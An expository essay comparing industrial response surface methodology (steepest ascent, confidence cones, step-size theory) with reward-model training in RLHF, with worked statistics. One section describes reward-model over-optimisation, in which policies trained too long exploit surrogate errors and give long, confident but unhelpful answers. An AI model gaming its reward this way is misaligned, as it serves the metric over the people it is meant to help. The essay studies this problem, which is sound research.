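# What sequential industrial experimentation teaches about trusting gradients of learned objectives

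## Moving along a fitted slope in factories and in AI training

Response surface methodology is a set of statistical techniques for improving industrial processes by experiment. The experimenter wants to raise a measured result (the response), such as the yield of a chemical reaction, and can change several settings (the factors), such as temperature and reaction time. The experimenter has no exact formula connecting the factors to the response, so they make a few runs, fit a simple equation to the results, and use its slope to decide how to change the settings next. George Box, a statistician, and K. B. Wilson, a chemist, developed the approach at the chemical company ICI in England and published it as *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions* (1951).

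Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they train a chatbot to give answers that people prefer. They cannot ask a person about every answer the chatbot might give, so they collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a model that predicts those judgements, and adjust the chatbot in whatever direction raises the model's score. Like the industrial equation, this model is a surrogate that is easy to compute and stands in for a measurement that is expensive to make. Its slope is only an estimate, which usually gets worse as the chatbot moves away from the region where the data came from.

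Industrial experimenters have had seventy-five years to learn how far they can follow an estimated slope before fitting a new one. It is unclear how much of this experience helps AI developers, because an engineer normally measures the yield at each step, while a developer can train on a learned objective for a long time without collecting new human judgments.

### Why industrial experiments became small

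Box (1999) recalled in *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II* that his colleagues at ICI derided the idea of statistically designed experiments in 1948, telling him they had already tried them without success. They had tried full factorial experiments, which run every combination of the chosen levels of every factor, so five factors at four levels each require 1,024 runs. The ICI teams fixed the whole plan at the start, when they knew least about the process. They began a few of these experiments and abandoned them after some early runs, when the chemists could see that the pressures and temperatures ought to be much higher or that they had left out an important factor.

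Statisticians had developed these designs for agriculture, where one year's trials guide the next year's. Leaving out a question can delay the answer by a year, so it makes sense to put every question into one experiment. At ICI, results usually arrived within days or hours, and occasionally within minutes. A small experiment that turned out to be badly aimed did little harm, since the next one could start almost at once and use what the first had found. Box thought the engineers were right to refuse any method that stopped them from working this way. In *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, Box (1991) quoted with approval the paradox that one can properly plan an experiment only after completing it.

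Small experiments, however, average out less of the random variation than large ones do. Box and Wilson expected their methods to be useful where "experimentation is sequential and the error fairly small", and having a small error matters as much as being able to experiment in sequence.

### One turn of the industrial loop

A worked example in NIST's *Single response*, a page from the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows how the loop begins. A chemical process runs at 200 °C with a reaction time of 200 minutes. The engineer tries the four combinations of 170 or 230 °C with 150 or 250 minutes, and also repeats the current setting five times. Degrees and minutes are not comparable, so the engineer rescales each factor to make its low level −1 and its high level +1. In these coded units, with x₁ for temperature and x₂ for time, the best-fitting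 plane for the yield is

ŷ = 40.64 − 1.29x₁ + 11.14x₂

Steepest ascent means changing the factors in proportion to these two coefficients, which raises the fitted plane more than any other move of the same length in coded units. Here a move of one unit lowers the temperature by about 3.5 °C and lengthens the reaction by about 50 minutes. The engineer continues along this line, measuring the yield at each stop, until it no longer improves, then runs a new factorial experiment and follows the new slope.

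The first slope is a rough estimate, since the yield varied from 29.7% to 48.3% across five repeated runs at identical settings. The residual variance implies a standard error of about 3.6 for each coefficient, so the data support longer reaction times fairly well but don't establish even the sign of the temperature effect. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a confidence cone, the set of directions that the data do not rule out.

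Measurements along the path also test the plane. *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives an example from plasma etching, a step in making integrated circuits. The goal was an etch rate of about 1,000 ångströms per minute, and the best run of the original experiment had reached 890. At three points along the path, the plane predicted rates of 854, 949 and 1,044, and the measured rates were 845, 950 and 1,040. Despite this close agreement, the chapter recommends a new experiment around the best point, because the third point lies well outside the region of the original runs and the true direction of ascent may have changed.

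### When the surface begins to curve

Box and Liu (1998), in *Product Design with Response Surface Methods*, carried the loop through to its later stages with paper helicopters, measuring flight time. They first tested eight factors in sixteen helicopter designs and dropped each design four times. The fitted plane predicted longer flights with longer wings and a shorter, narrower body. They then built five helicopters along that slope. The third flew for 3.47 seconds on average, compared with 2.23 seconds in the first experiment, and the fourth and fifth did worse. A second factorial experiment near the best design gave a new slope, and following it raised the flight time to 3.70 seconds.

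By the third experiment, some interactions, which measure how far the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, had grown almost as large as some of the direct effects. A plane cannot represent interactions, so Box and Liu added twelve runs to the ones they already had and fitted a second-order equation, which includes squares and products of the factors and here had fifteen coefficients. They expected the fitted surface to have a peak, but it had a saddle. Flight times rose in both directions along one line through the centre, and helicopters on either side of the centre flew for more than 4 seconds.

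Box and Liu also made a mistake. On the second path they should have changed wing area and body length in the ratio 8 to 17, but they used 8 to 11, which is about eleven degrees off course in coded units. They still found a better helicopter because they chose it by its measured flight time. They remarked that errors in an iterative scheme of this kind tend to correct themselves.

That is true only on reasonably smooth surfaces. Box imagined a game in which the experimenter picks a strategy and a devil's advocate then picks the surface. The devil's advocate counters steepest ascent by choosing a bumpy surface.

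### Fitting a reward model to people's choices

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the surrogate is a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains the usual procedure to statisticians. The procedure starts with a language model already trained on large amounts of text and on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question. Choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In one of the paper's examples, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One system replied "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred the second.

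The reward model gives each answer A a score r(A). Developers commonly link scores to choices with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. If the gap is 3, the chance is about 95%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them. Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people made.

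In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, fitted by logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. This is close in form to Box and Wilson's plane but has many more inputs. NIST's engineer had two factors, while a language model of GPT-3's size produces 12,288 features. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, so the score can also curve.

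A reward model is also local, in roughly the way a fitted plane is. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of scores reproduces people's preferences exactly under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting reward model depends on which system's answers people compared. Similarly, the slope of a plane fitted to a curved hillside depends on where the experimenter placed the runs.

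### Training a policy, and training it too long

The policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses its outputs. For a chatbot, it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a given question. During training the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues treat as standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, restricts how much the policy can change in one update. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the starting policy in total, so that training maximises

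average reward − τ × KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, and averages this over answers drawn from the trained policy. If a chatbot originally gave two answers equally often and now gives one of them 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With no change it is zero.

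KL divergence is an imperfect measure of distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting reward, while a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while barely increasing it. They consider KL divergence useful for tracking one training method but unsuitable for comparing different methods.

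Gao and colleagues call it over-optimisation when training against a surrogate goes on so long that it harms the true objective. According to the RLHF Book's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, the reward keeps climbing during training while separate evaluations peak and then decline. Typical symptoms include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than before.

The lecture calls this a problem of measurement, not generalisation. That is fair for the policy, which does get better at earning reward, but Liu and colleagues' explanation for the reward model does involve generalisation. Training changes which answers the policy produces, and the new answers may be rare or absent in the reward model's training data. Training also favours answers with high scores, including scores that are high by mistake. A reward model with small errors on average can therefore have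 large errors on the answers the trained policy produces.

If the reward model fails because the policy has left the region of its data, new judgements in the new region should help, just as a new factorial experiment does in a factory. But if people consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, new judgements of the same kind will repeat the error. An engineer with a faulty thermometer has the same problem, and steepest ascent doesn't correct it.

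### Where the two procedures match

| Industrial experiment | Training on a reward model | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Policy | Loose. An engineer changes a few settings, and training changes a whole network. |
| Runs | Human judgements | Partial. A run measures the response directly, and a judgement ranks two outputs. |
| First- or second-order polynomial | Reward model | Good in purpose. The reward model has a far more flexible shape. |
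| Coded distance from the centre of the experiment | KL divergence from the starting policy | Fairly good for small moves, if one takes the square root of KL. |
| New experiment around the best point | New comparisons of the trained policy's outputs | Good, when developers collect them. |

Both methods limit distance by subtracting a penalty from the surrogate. A plane has no highest point, so without a limit steepest ascent would continue forever. NIST derives the path by maximising the fitted response minus a multiplier λ times the squared coded distance. The training objective above has the same structure, with τ in place of λ and KL divergence in place of squared distance. Both problems have exact solutions. The engineer's best point is the vector of coefficients divided by 2λ. The ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/τ) and rescales the results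 to sum to one. A smaller λ or τ gives a longer move in the same direction, which is set by the surrogate, but neither formula determines what value to choose.

The main difference is how often the true objective is measured. Each stop on a path of steepest ascent produces a new measurement of the true response. With a reward model, as *AlpacaFarm* (2023) explains, an algorithm can optimise against the model instead of asking for more human comparisons. The procedure sets no limit on the number of updates between human judgements. The plasma-etching engineer would be in the same position if they calculated etch rates of 854, 949 and 1,044 from the fitted plane and continued without switching on the machine. The calculated etch rate would go on rising indefinitely.

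Some developers do go back. According to *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025), they often alternate between reward learning and policy training in rounds, measuring KL divergence in each round from the policy that began it. This resembles centring a new factorial experiment on the best point so far. To avoid the cost of human judgement, other developers may have another AI system make the comparisons, which gives them plenty of new data but also puts a second surrogate between the policy and the people it is meant to please. For mathematics and programming, automatic checkers can often replace the reward model, and much less of the industrial comparison then applies.

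No published work seems to make the full comparison between steepest ascent and reward models of human judgement, so the correspondences in the table are inferences. Several authors have come close. Liu and colleagues treat choosing which answers to compare as a problem of sequential experimental design, and *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) applies the classical theory of optimal designs to that choice. The informal study notes *Response Surface Methods* liken the industrial method to reinforcement learning but do not discuss human judgement.

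The closest parallel is an algorithm in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026). It fits a model to pairwise choices and looks for better candidates only within a trust region, a neighbourhood of the best point so far. The region doubles, up to a maximum, after a set number of consecutive successful rounds and halves after a set number of failures. The algorithm searches for a single best point rather than training a policy, but it collects new comparisons and refits the model every round, which ordinary reward-model training does not.

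Anyone who follows a surrogate has to decide which direction to take, given that the slope is an estimate, and how far to go. They must also decide when to collect new human judgements (re-query) and when to train the surrogate again (re-fit). Re-querying does not always require re-fitting. An engineer takes several measurements along a path before fitting another plane. Similarly, a developer could ask people to compare the current policy with an earlier one, and stop training if they no longer prefer the current one, without retraining the reward model.

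## Statistical theory of the direction of a fitted slope

The NIST engineer chose a direction from nine runs, five of which repeated the same setting. Another nine runs would have given different coefficients, and so a different direction. Statisticians can estimate how much the direction would vary, at least when the surface is close to a plane, and their results also suggest when a rough direction is good enough.

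### From nine runs to a direction

NIST lists the yields in full:

| Temperature (°C) | Time (minutes) | Yield (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 150 | 32.79 |
| 230 | 150 | 24.07 |
| 170 | 250 | 48.94 |
| 230 | 250 | 52.49 |
| 200 | 200 | 38.89, 48.29, 29.68, 46.50, 44.15 |

The time coefficient, 11.14, is the sum of the two yields at 250 minutes minus the sum of the two at 150 minutes, divided by four. The same calculation for temperature gives −1.2925. The intercept, 40.644, is the mean of all nine yields. The five centre runs don't affect either slope, because both coded factors are zero there.

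Going from 170 to 230 °C lowered the yield by 8.7 points at the short reaction time and raised it by 3.6 points at the long one. A plane has only one temperature coefficient, which averages these two effects into a slight fall. Steepest ascent therefore lowers the temperature, even though the highest of the nine yields came from a hot run.

NIST uses two tests to check whether a plane is adequate. If the true surface were a plane, the mean of the four outer runs (39.6) and the mean of the five centre runs (41.5) would differ only through noise. Noise alone would produce a gap of at least 1.9 points about 71% of the time (p = 0.71). The second test is for lack of fit, which here amounts to testing for interaction between temperature and time, and it gives a p-value of 0.46.

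Neither result is very reassuring, because with so few runs the tests could detect only severe departures from a plane. To be significant at the 5% level, the gap between the means would have had to exceed about 12.5 points, more than the time coefficient, and the interaction coefficient, estimated at 3.1, would have had to exceed about 10. Even the existence of a slope is slightly doubtful, because the plane's p-value is 0.069, though NIST counts it as significant.

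To find the direction of steepest ascent, fix the length of the move at ρ coded units and look for the point at that distance where the plane is highest. Lagrange's method subtracts a multiple λ of the constraint from the quantity to be maximised:

L = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ − λ(x₁² + x₂² − ρ²)

Setting the derivative with respect to each factor to zero gives bᵢ − 2λxᵢ = 0, or xᵢ = bᵢ/2λ. Putting this back into the constraint gives 2λ = |b|/ρ, where |b| = √(b₁² + b₂²) is the length of the fitted slope. Hence

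xᵢ = ρbᵢ/|b|

For the chemical process, |b| is 11.21. A move of one coded unit ends at x₁ = −0.115 and x₂ = 0.993, where the plane predicts a yield 11.2 points higher than at the centre.

### The confidence cone

The formula for the confidence cone goes back to work that Box published in 1955 and presented again in a 1987 textbook with the statistician Norman Draper. Take any candidate direction and suppose that the true slope points exactly that way. Whatever part of the fitted slope lies at right angles to the candidate must then be noise. If that part is too long for noise to explain, the candidate is rejected, and the cone contains all the candidates that remain. When a candidate makes an angle θ with the fitted slope, the perpendicular part has length |b| sin θ, so the candidate stays in the cone if

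|b|² sin² θ ≤ (k − 1)s²F

*Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* gives the largest angle that satisfies this condition as arcsin √((k − 1)s²F/|b|²). Here k is the number of factors, s is the standard error of each coefficient, and F is a cut-off from the F distribution, which statisticians use to compare variances.

In the chemical example, |b|² is 125.8 and s² is the error variance, 52.46, divided by 4, or 13.11. NIST uses a cut-off of 5.99 and obtains a cone that extends 52.2 degrees either side of the fitted direction. This is a small mistake, because 5.99 is the cut-off for 6 degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the noise) and the error variance has only 5. The correct cut-off is 6.61, which widens the cone to about 56 degrees either side. An engineer who treated the curvature term as noise would have 6 degrees of freedom for both the error variance and the cut-off,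 and would get 47 degrees. NIST's advice not to take a large step seems right in all three cases.

The plasma-etching engineer had a much more precise estimate of which direction to move. The fitted slope was more than six times as long as the standard error of a coefficient, so the same formula gives an angle of about 24 degrees.

The cone assumes that the surface is a tilted plane, so the NIST data can yield a 95% cone even though the slope as a whole isn't significant at the 5% level. If the noise is so large that the right-hand side of the inequality exceeds |b|², the formula excludes no direction.

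Sztendur's *Precision of the Path of Steepest Ascent in Response Surface Methodology* (2005) extended the method to coefficients with unequal or correlated errors. In one example, a Chrysler experiment on defects in moulded grille panels, the cone for two factors had a half-angle of 28 degrees and excluded 84.5% of all directions. With a third factor, the cone excluded 90.5% of directions even though its half-angle had grown to between 32 and 40 degrees, depending on which way one measures it. This can happen because a cone of a given width takes up a smaller share of the possible directions as the number of factors rises. With 100 factors, a cone could exclude 96% of directions and still have a half-angle of 80 degrees, so the angle is more useful than the percentage excluded.

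The Chrysler example also shows how much a cone can depend on assumptions about noise. The response was a count of defects. When Sztendur switched to a model designed for counts, the three-factor region excluded 99% of directions, or about 98% after adjusting for counts that varied more than the model predicted. Sztendur then checked the second figure with a bootstrap, refitting the model to many simulated data sets, and found that the supposed 95% region was closer to an 84% region. The corrected region excluded 96.9% of directions. People's choices between two chatbot answers are also unlike the normally distributed measurements behind the original formula, so a cone calculated for a reward model would probably need a similar check.

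### What an error in direction costs

When the response surface is a plane whose true slope has length B, a move of length ρ at an angle θ to the true direction raises the response by ρB cos θ. Any angle below 90 degrees therefore gives some improvement, and small angles lose little of the available gain. The eleven-degree mistake that Box and Liu made with their paper helicopters would lose less than 2% of it. If the true direction lay at the edge of the 56-degree cone, the chemical engineer would still get 56% of the available gain. A move at 80 degrees would get 17%.

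This is encouraging for someone with two factors, but the number of factors itself affects the angle. Suppose that each of k coefficients has an independent error with standard deviation s. The average squared length of the fitted slope is then B² + ks², because each coefficient adds its own error variance. The errors don't change the slope's average component along the true direction, which remains B. Dividing that component by the typical length gives the approximate expected cosine:

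expected cos θ ≈ B/√(B² + ks²)

In the NIST example, subtracting the estimated noise from |b|² suggests that B is about 2.8 times s. The table uses a ratio of 3.

| Number of factors | Expected cosine | Corresponding angle | Gain predicted by the plane, divided by true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 25° | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 73° | 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 88° | 1,100 |

The approximation is slightly low for two factors, where the exact average is 0.94, and becomes accurate as the number of factors grows. The last column follows from the same quantities. The plane predicts a gain of ρ|b|, which is inflated by noise in the fitted slope, while the true gain is only ρB cos θ. With 100 factors the experimenter still improves the response, but by about a twelfth of what the plane predicts. The experimenter would need about 5,000 times as many runs to bring the angle for 10,000 factors back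 to 25 degrees, all else being equal.

These figures are for a fixed B as k grows, which means that the extra factors add noise but no slope. If every factor had an equally steep slope, B would grow in proportion to √k and the cosine would not fall. Many reward-model features probably have little bearing on what people prefer, but it is hard to say how many.

The figures also assume independent errors of equal size. A factorial design provides these if the noise is constant, but training a neural network does not. The problem remains when errors are correlated, because the average squared length of any unbiased estimate is still B² plus the sum of the coefficients' error variances. That sum replaces ks², and it could be much smaller than the number of parameters would suggest. Developers usually start from a pretrained network and change it only modestly, which limits the variance but introduces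 some bias. The fitted slope of a reward model with 10,000 parameters therefore need not be 88 degrees out. Theorists also use this angle to compare a learned reward with a true one, but finding its actual value would require measuring it against human judgements.

A further difference seems to me more important than correlation, though it is an inference from the algebra and not an experimental result.

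An engineer who fits a new plane after each move gets new errors each time, and these partly cancel. After n moves on a straight slope, the noise term for the whole path falls from ks² to ks²/n. When a policy is updated a thousand times against one reward model, the same errors recur at every update, so they accumulate along with the true gain.

### Steepest in which units?

The path also depends on the units the experimenter uses. In coded units, the NIST path lowers the temperature by about 3.5 °C for every 50 minutes of extra reaction time. With the same data, calculating the gradient in degrees and minutes would give a drop of 9.7 °C, and calculating it in degrees and hours would give 0.003 °C, which is practically no change. NIST points out that rescaling doesn't change the signs of the coefficients, so all three paths lengthen the reaction and lower the temperature.

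Crockett and Chernoff (1955), in *Gradient Methods of Maximization*, stated the general rule that if a matrix M defines the squared length of a move x as xᵀMx, the steepest direction is M⁻¹g, where g is the ordinary gradient. They also found that repeated moves near a maximum progress fastest when M is chosen so that the surface curves equally in every direction, as measured by the distance M defines. This choice leads to Newton's method, which needs second derivatives, and an experimenter who has fitted only a plane has no estimate of these.

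Coded units substitute for that missing knowledge. By choosing ranges of 170 to 230 °C and 150 to 250 minutes, the engineer is in effect guessing that a change of 60 °C matters about as much as a change of 100 minutes. Sztendur notes that Box and Draper defended the dependence on scale because it combines the experimenter's prior knowledge with the data.

Kleijnen, den Hertog and Angün (2002), in *Response Surface Methodology's Steepest Ascent and Step Size Revisited*, preferred to remove the dependence on units. They multiply the fitted slope by the inverse of its estimated covariance matrix, which gives more weight to precisely estimated coefficients and makes the direction unaffected by a switch from inches to centimetres. In two-factor simulations, including some that stretched one factor's scale a thousandfold, the adjusted direction was generally closer to the true one than steepest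 ascent was. For an ordinary factorial experiment in coded units, however, the adjusted direction is the same as steepest ascent, so the experimenter's choice of high and low levels still affects the path.

Training a policy involves the same choice, because equal changes in a network's parameters can have very different effects on its outputs. Suppose a single parameter w sets the probability of giving answer A rather than B to p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)). Moving w from 0 to 1 raises p from 50% to 73%, with a KL divergence of 0.11. Moving w from 5 to 6 raises p from 99.3% to 99.8%, with a KL divergence of only 0.0018.

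For small changes, KL divergence is approximately half a squared distance of Crockett and Chernoff's kind, with M equal to the information matrix, which describes how strongly the parameters affect the output probabilities. Steepest ascent in this distance is called the natural gradient. If A scores Δ more than B in the example, the ordinary gradient with respect to w is p(1 − p)Δ, which almost vanishes when p is close to 0 or 1. The natural gradient divides this by the information, which is p(1 − p), leaving Δ. It therefore moves w by the same amount whether the policy gives answer A half the time or once in a thousand times. The ideal policy under a KL penalty also changes w by an amount that doesn't depend on p.

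Measuring distance in output probabilities avoids the problem of arbitrary units inside the network, but it doesn't make the reward model's slope more accurate. A mistaken score changes the odds of a rare answer by the same factor as those of a common one, and the reward model may have been trained on few human judgements of rare answers.

### How many runs to spend on one slope

Brooks and Mickey asked in 1961 how many runs an experimenter should make before taking a step. According to Sztendur, they judged this by the improvement from a step of a given size, divided by the number of runs used to find its direction. This ratio was highest with one more run than the number of factors, the fewest runs that can determine a plane.

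The cosine formula shows why. If a single run has standard deviation σ, then N well-placed runs give each coefficient a squared standard error of about σ²/N. The gain per run is therefore proportional to

B/(N√(B² + kσ²/N)) = B/√(B²N² + kσ²N)

which falls whenever N increases. Doubling the number of runs improves the direction, but never by enough to double the gain.

By this standard, the NIST engineer should have made three runs instead of nine, and the five centre runs contributed nothing. But three runs would have left no information about the noise, so the engineer could not have calculated a cone or tested for curvature. The criterion also does not count the runs made along the path. If each path needs m runs, N + m replaces the first N in the formula above, and the best N can be larger. It still never exceeds m unless the minimum of k + 1 already does.

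An experimenter who wants to know the direction accurately needs many more runs than the six that Brooks and Mickey's rule would allow for five factors. Sztendur calculated the chance that a five-factor experiment would exclude at least 98% of directions, leaving a cone with a half-angle of about 34 degrees or less. When the squared length of the slope was twice the variance of a single run, the chance was 9% with eight runs, 50% with sixteen and 98% with thirty-two.

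Their result makes sense for someone who will soon measure the response again and fit a new slope. It suggests that AI developers might do better to collect human judgements in frequent small batches than in one large batch, if the cost per judgement is the same. It does not support following a rough slope through thousands of updates without new judgements.

### Spacing the runs when the plane is wrong

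Wider spacing also makes the slope more precise. If the NIST engineer had doubled both ranges and a plane had still fit, the cone's half-angle would have fallen from 56 degrees to about 25. The safety limits prevented this, since 150 minutes was already the shortest time allowed. A plane is also less likely to fit over a wider region.

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, looked for the best compromise. In their simplest case, the experimenter fits a straight line over a region scaled to run from −1 to +1, while the true curve is quadratic. Let c be the average squared distance of the runs from the centre, and let α be the size of the quadratic term relative to the noise. The squared error of the fitted line, averaged over the region and expressed in units of the noise, is

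1 + 1/(3c) + α²[(c − 1/3)² + 4/45]

The terms before α² come from noise and shrink as the runs spread out. The rest comes from fitting a straight line to a curve, and is smallest when c is 1/3, a typical distance of 0.58 from the centre. If noise were the only source of error, the best design would place the runs as far apart as possible. When noise and curvature contribute equally to the error, the best distance is only 0.62, and it rises to 0.72 when noise contributes four times as much as curvature. Box and Draper concluded that, if experimenters had to simplify, "it might be better to ignore sampling variation rather than to ignore bias".

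Myers, Khuri and Carter (1986), in *Response Surface Methodology*, found these arguments convincing and credited the paper with influencing much of the later research on design. But the criterion concerns the height of the fitted surface, while steepest ascent uses only its slope. In the symmetrical designs that Box and Draper recommend, quadratic terms bias the intercept but not the slopes at the centre. Cubic terms bias the slopes by an amount that grows with the square of the spacing. Someone who cares only about direction can therefore probably use a spacing somewhat wider than 0.6, though it is hard to say how much wider without knowing the cubic terms.

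Box and Draper also wanted designs that would reveal when a plane was inadequate, which is the main reason for centre runs. In a two-level factorial experiment every run is equally far from the centre, so purely quadratic effects shift all the results equally and look like a change in the intercept. Centre runs separate the two, and repeating them gives an estimate of noise that doesn't depend on the plane being right. If they reveal curvature, the experimenter can add runs and fit a second-order surface, as Box and Liu did.

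The comparison with the centre detects only the sum of the quadratic coefficients. A saddle, such as the one Box and Liu found with their helicopters, curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another, so the coefficients can partly or wholly cancel and the test may miss strong curvature.

AI developers could borrow the idea of repeated runs by asking several people to judge the same pairs of answers. The disagreements would give an estimate of the noise in human judgement, and the developers could check whether the reward model's predicted preference rates differed from the observed rates by more than that noise. With only a few judgements per pair, this test, like NIST's, would miss all but the largest errors.

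## Statistical theory of how far to follow a fitted slope

After choosing a direction, the NIST engineer had to decide how large a step to take. NIST advises picking a convenient step in one factor and scaling the others to match, with a smaller step when the confidence cone is wide. The engineer chose steps of 50 minutes, or one coded unit of time. A longer step seemed unwise because the fitted plane explained only 66% of the variation in the first nine yields.

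### Five runs along the path

| Stop | Temperature (°C) | Time (minutes) | Yield predicted by the plane (%) | Measured yield (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196.5 | 250 | 51.9 | 56.2 |
| 2 | 193.0 | 300 | 63.2 | 71.49 |
| 3 | 189.5 | 350 | 74.5 | 75.63 |
| 4 | 186.0 | 400 | 85.8 | 72.31 |
| 5 | 182.5 | 450 | 97.1 | 72.10 |

The plane's predictions were too low at the first two stops, about right at the third, and much too high after that. It was bound to fail by a sixth stop, where it predicts an impossible yield of 108%.

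The yield first fell at the fourth stop, by 3.3 points. The five repeated runs in the first experiment had a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 10.6. Two runs at identical settings would show a drop of 3.3 points or more about 38% of the time. Even if the yield had still been rising by 11.3 points a step, as the plane predicted, noise would have produced an apparent drop about one time in seven.

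The engineer therefore made another run and stopped only after a second drop, which is a much stronger test than a single drop. If the predicted rise had continued, two drops in a row would have happened about once in 400 times. If the yield had been rising by 5 points a step, they would have happened about 4% of the time, compared with 32% for a single drop. *Stopping rules for steepest ascent in experimental optimization* describes some experimenters who stop at the first drop and others who wait for three in a row.

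The engineer then ran a second factorial experiment around the third stop, with five repeated runs at the centre. These averaged a 72.0% yield, whereas the earlier single run there had given 75.6%. The highest of several noisy results tends to be one that noise has raised. The yields at 300, 400 and 450 minutes were also close to 72%, so the top of the path was probably flatter than the original runs along it suggested.

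### How the slope had changed

The four outer runs of the second experiment averaged 59.7%, 12.3 points below the centre. In the first experiment the gap was only 1.9 points. The 12.3-point gap has a p-value of 0.054, which NIST treats as significant evidence of curvature.

The slope had also turned by about 75 degrees. Its coefficients went from −1.3 to −11.1 for temperature and from 11.1 to 1.6 for time between the first and second experiments. According to the new plane, moving another coded unit along the old path would add only 2.9 points, while moving the same distance along the new slope would add 11.2.

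Some of this change is noise, but one should expect a large turn even without noise. At the highest point along a straight line, the surface has no slope in the direction of the line, so any remaining slope is at right angles to it. An experimenter who follows a path to its highest point can therefore no longer use the old direction to climb, and needs new runs on either side of the path to find the next direction.

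This also explains why *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* recommends a new experiment in the plasma-etching example, even though the plane's predictions had held at all three stops. Three runs along one line can show that the response is rising along it, but not whether it would rise faster in another direction.

The close agreement was also partly luck. The four centre runs had a standard deviation of about 25, and extrapolation increases the uncertainty. The error at the third stop was 4, but an error of around 50 would not have been surprising.

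At NIST's second location a plane was no longer adequate, so the engineer added four runs, each changing one factor, and fitted a second-order equation:

ŷ = 72.0 − 11.78x₁ + 0.74x₂ − 7.25x₁² − 7.55x₂² − 4.85x₁x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are zero at the new centre. NIST reports that the equation peaks at about 162 °C and 367 minutes, with a predicted yield of 77.6%. A confirmation run gave 76.5%. One run with this much noise is weak confirmation of a gain of 5 or 6 points, but the improvement over the whole search, which started at a yield of about 41.5%, is clear. Roughly 30 of the 35 points gained came from following a single slope whose confidence cone extended 56 degrees to either side.

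### The best distance and the break-even distance

Suppose that the response initially rises by g for each unit of distance, and that the slope becomes less steep by c for each unit travelled. The gain after a distance r is then

gain = gr − cr²/2

The derivative, g − cr, is zero at the best distance, r = g/c. The gain there is g²/(2c), half of the g²/c that a plane with the correct initial slope would predict. The gain falls back to zero at the break-even distance, r = 2g/c, and is negative beyond it.

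Near the best distance, small errors reduce the gain only slightly. Going half as far or one and a half times as far still gives 75% of the maximum gain, but going twice as far gives none.

A quadratic curve fitted to the NIST path, starting from the average of the original centre runs, gives g ≈ 19 points per step and c ≈ 5.3. The best distance is then about 3.6 steps and the break-even distance about 7.2, or a reaction time of 560 minutes. But the engineer could not have calculated this in advance, because the original plane gave g = 11.3 and no value for c. The second-order equation fitted later gives c ≈ 14 in the same direction, and using that with the plane's slope would have put the best distance before the first stop. Curvature is hard to estimate from a few noisy runs and can change from place to place, which is a good reason to measure along the path.

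Noise in the slope makes overshooting more likely. Let B again be the length of the true slope and s the standard error of each of the k coefficients. Suppose that the surface curves equally in every direction and that the experimenter somehow knows c. Using the length of the fitted slope in place of g, the experimenter moves a distance |b|/c. The average gain is

(B² − ks²)/2c

The average gain from the move is negative whenever ks² is greater than B², where k is the number of factors, s is the error in each coefficient and B is the size of the true slope. If B is three times s, the move does harm on average once there are more than nine factors. With 100 factors, it goes about six times as far as the distance at which the average gain falls to zero.

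The experimenter can correct for this by multiplying the step by B²/(B² + ks²), which restores a positive average gain for any number of factors. With 100 factors, the step should be about a twelfth as long. This gives a statistical reason for NIST's advice to take small steps when the cone is wide, because the best stopping place is closer than an uncertain slope suggests.

### The best predicted point at each distance

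A second-order equation includes an estimate of curvature, so it can have a peak. Going straight to that peak may still be a mistake. In one textbook example, the runs covered values from −1 to +1 for both factors, but the fitted peak was at −5.2 and −2.7. *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* calls it sensible to move towards such a point but foolish to move all the way.

Ridge analysis finds the highest predicted response at each distance R from the centre. Let b hold the linear coefficients, and let Q be a symmetric matrix with the squared-term coefficients on its diagonal and half of each interaction coefficient elsewhere. The method maximises

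b₀ + bᵀx + xᵀQx − μ(xᵀx − R²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = ½(μI − Q)⁻¹b

where I is the identity matrix. The multiplier μ controls the distance. When it is very large, Q hardly matters and the solution is a short step of steepest ascent. As μ decreases, the solution moves outwards and the path bends to take account of curvature. To get a maximum, the experimenter must keep μ above the largest eigenvalue of Q, which measures how the surface bends in the direction where it curves downwards least, or upwards most.

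For the NIST equation, μ = 5.5 gives a point half a coded unit from the centre, at 175 °C and 356 minutes, with a predicted yield of 76.3%. Setting μ to zero gives the peak, 0.99 units from the centre. With μ at about −1.5, the path passes the peak and reaches 1.4 units, where the best predicted yield at that distance has fallen to 76.7%. Going half the distance to the peak gives about three-quarters of the predicted improvement, as in the simple formula above.

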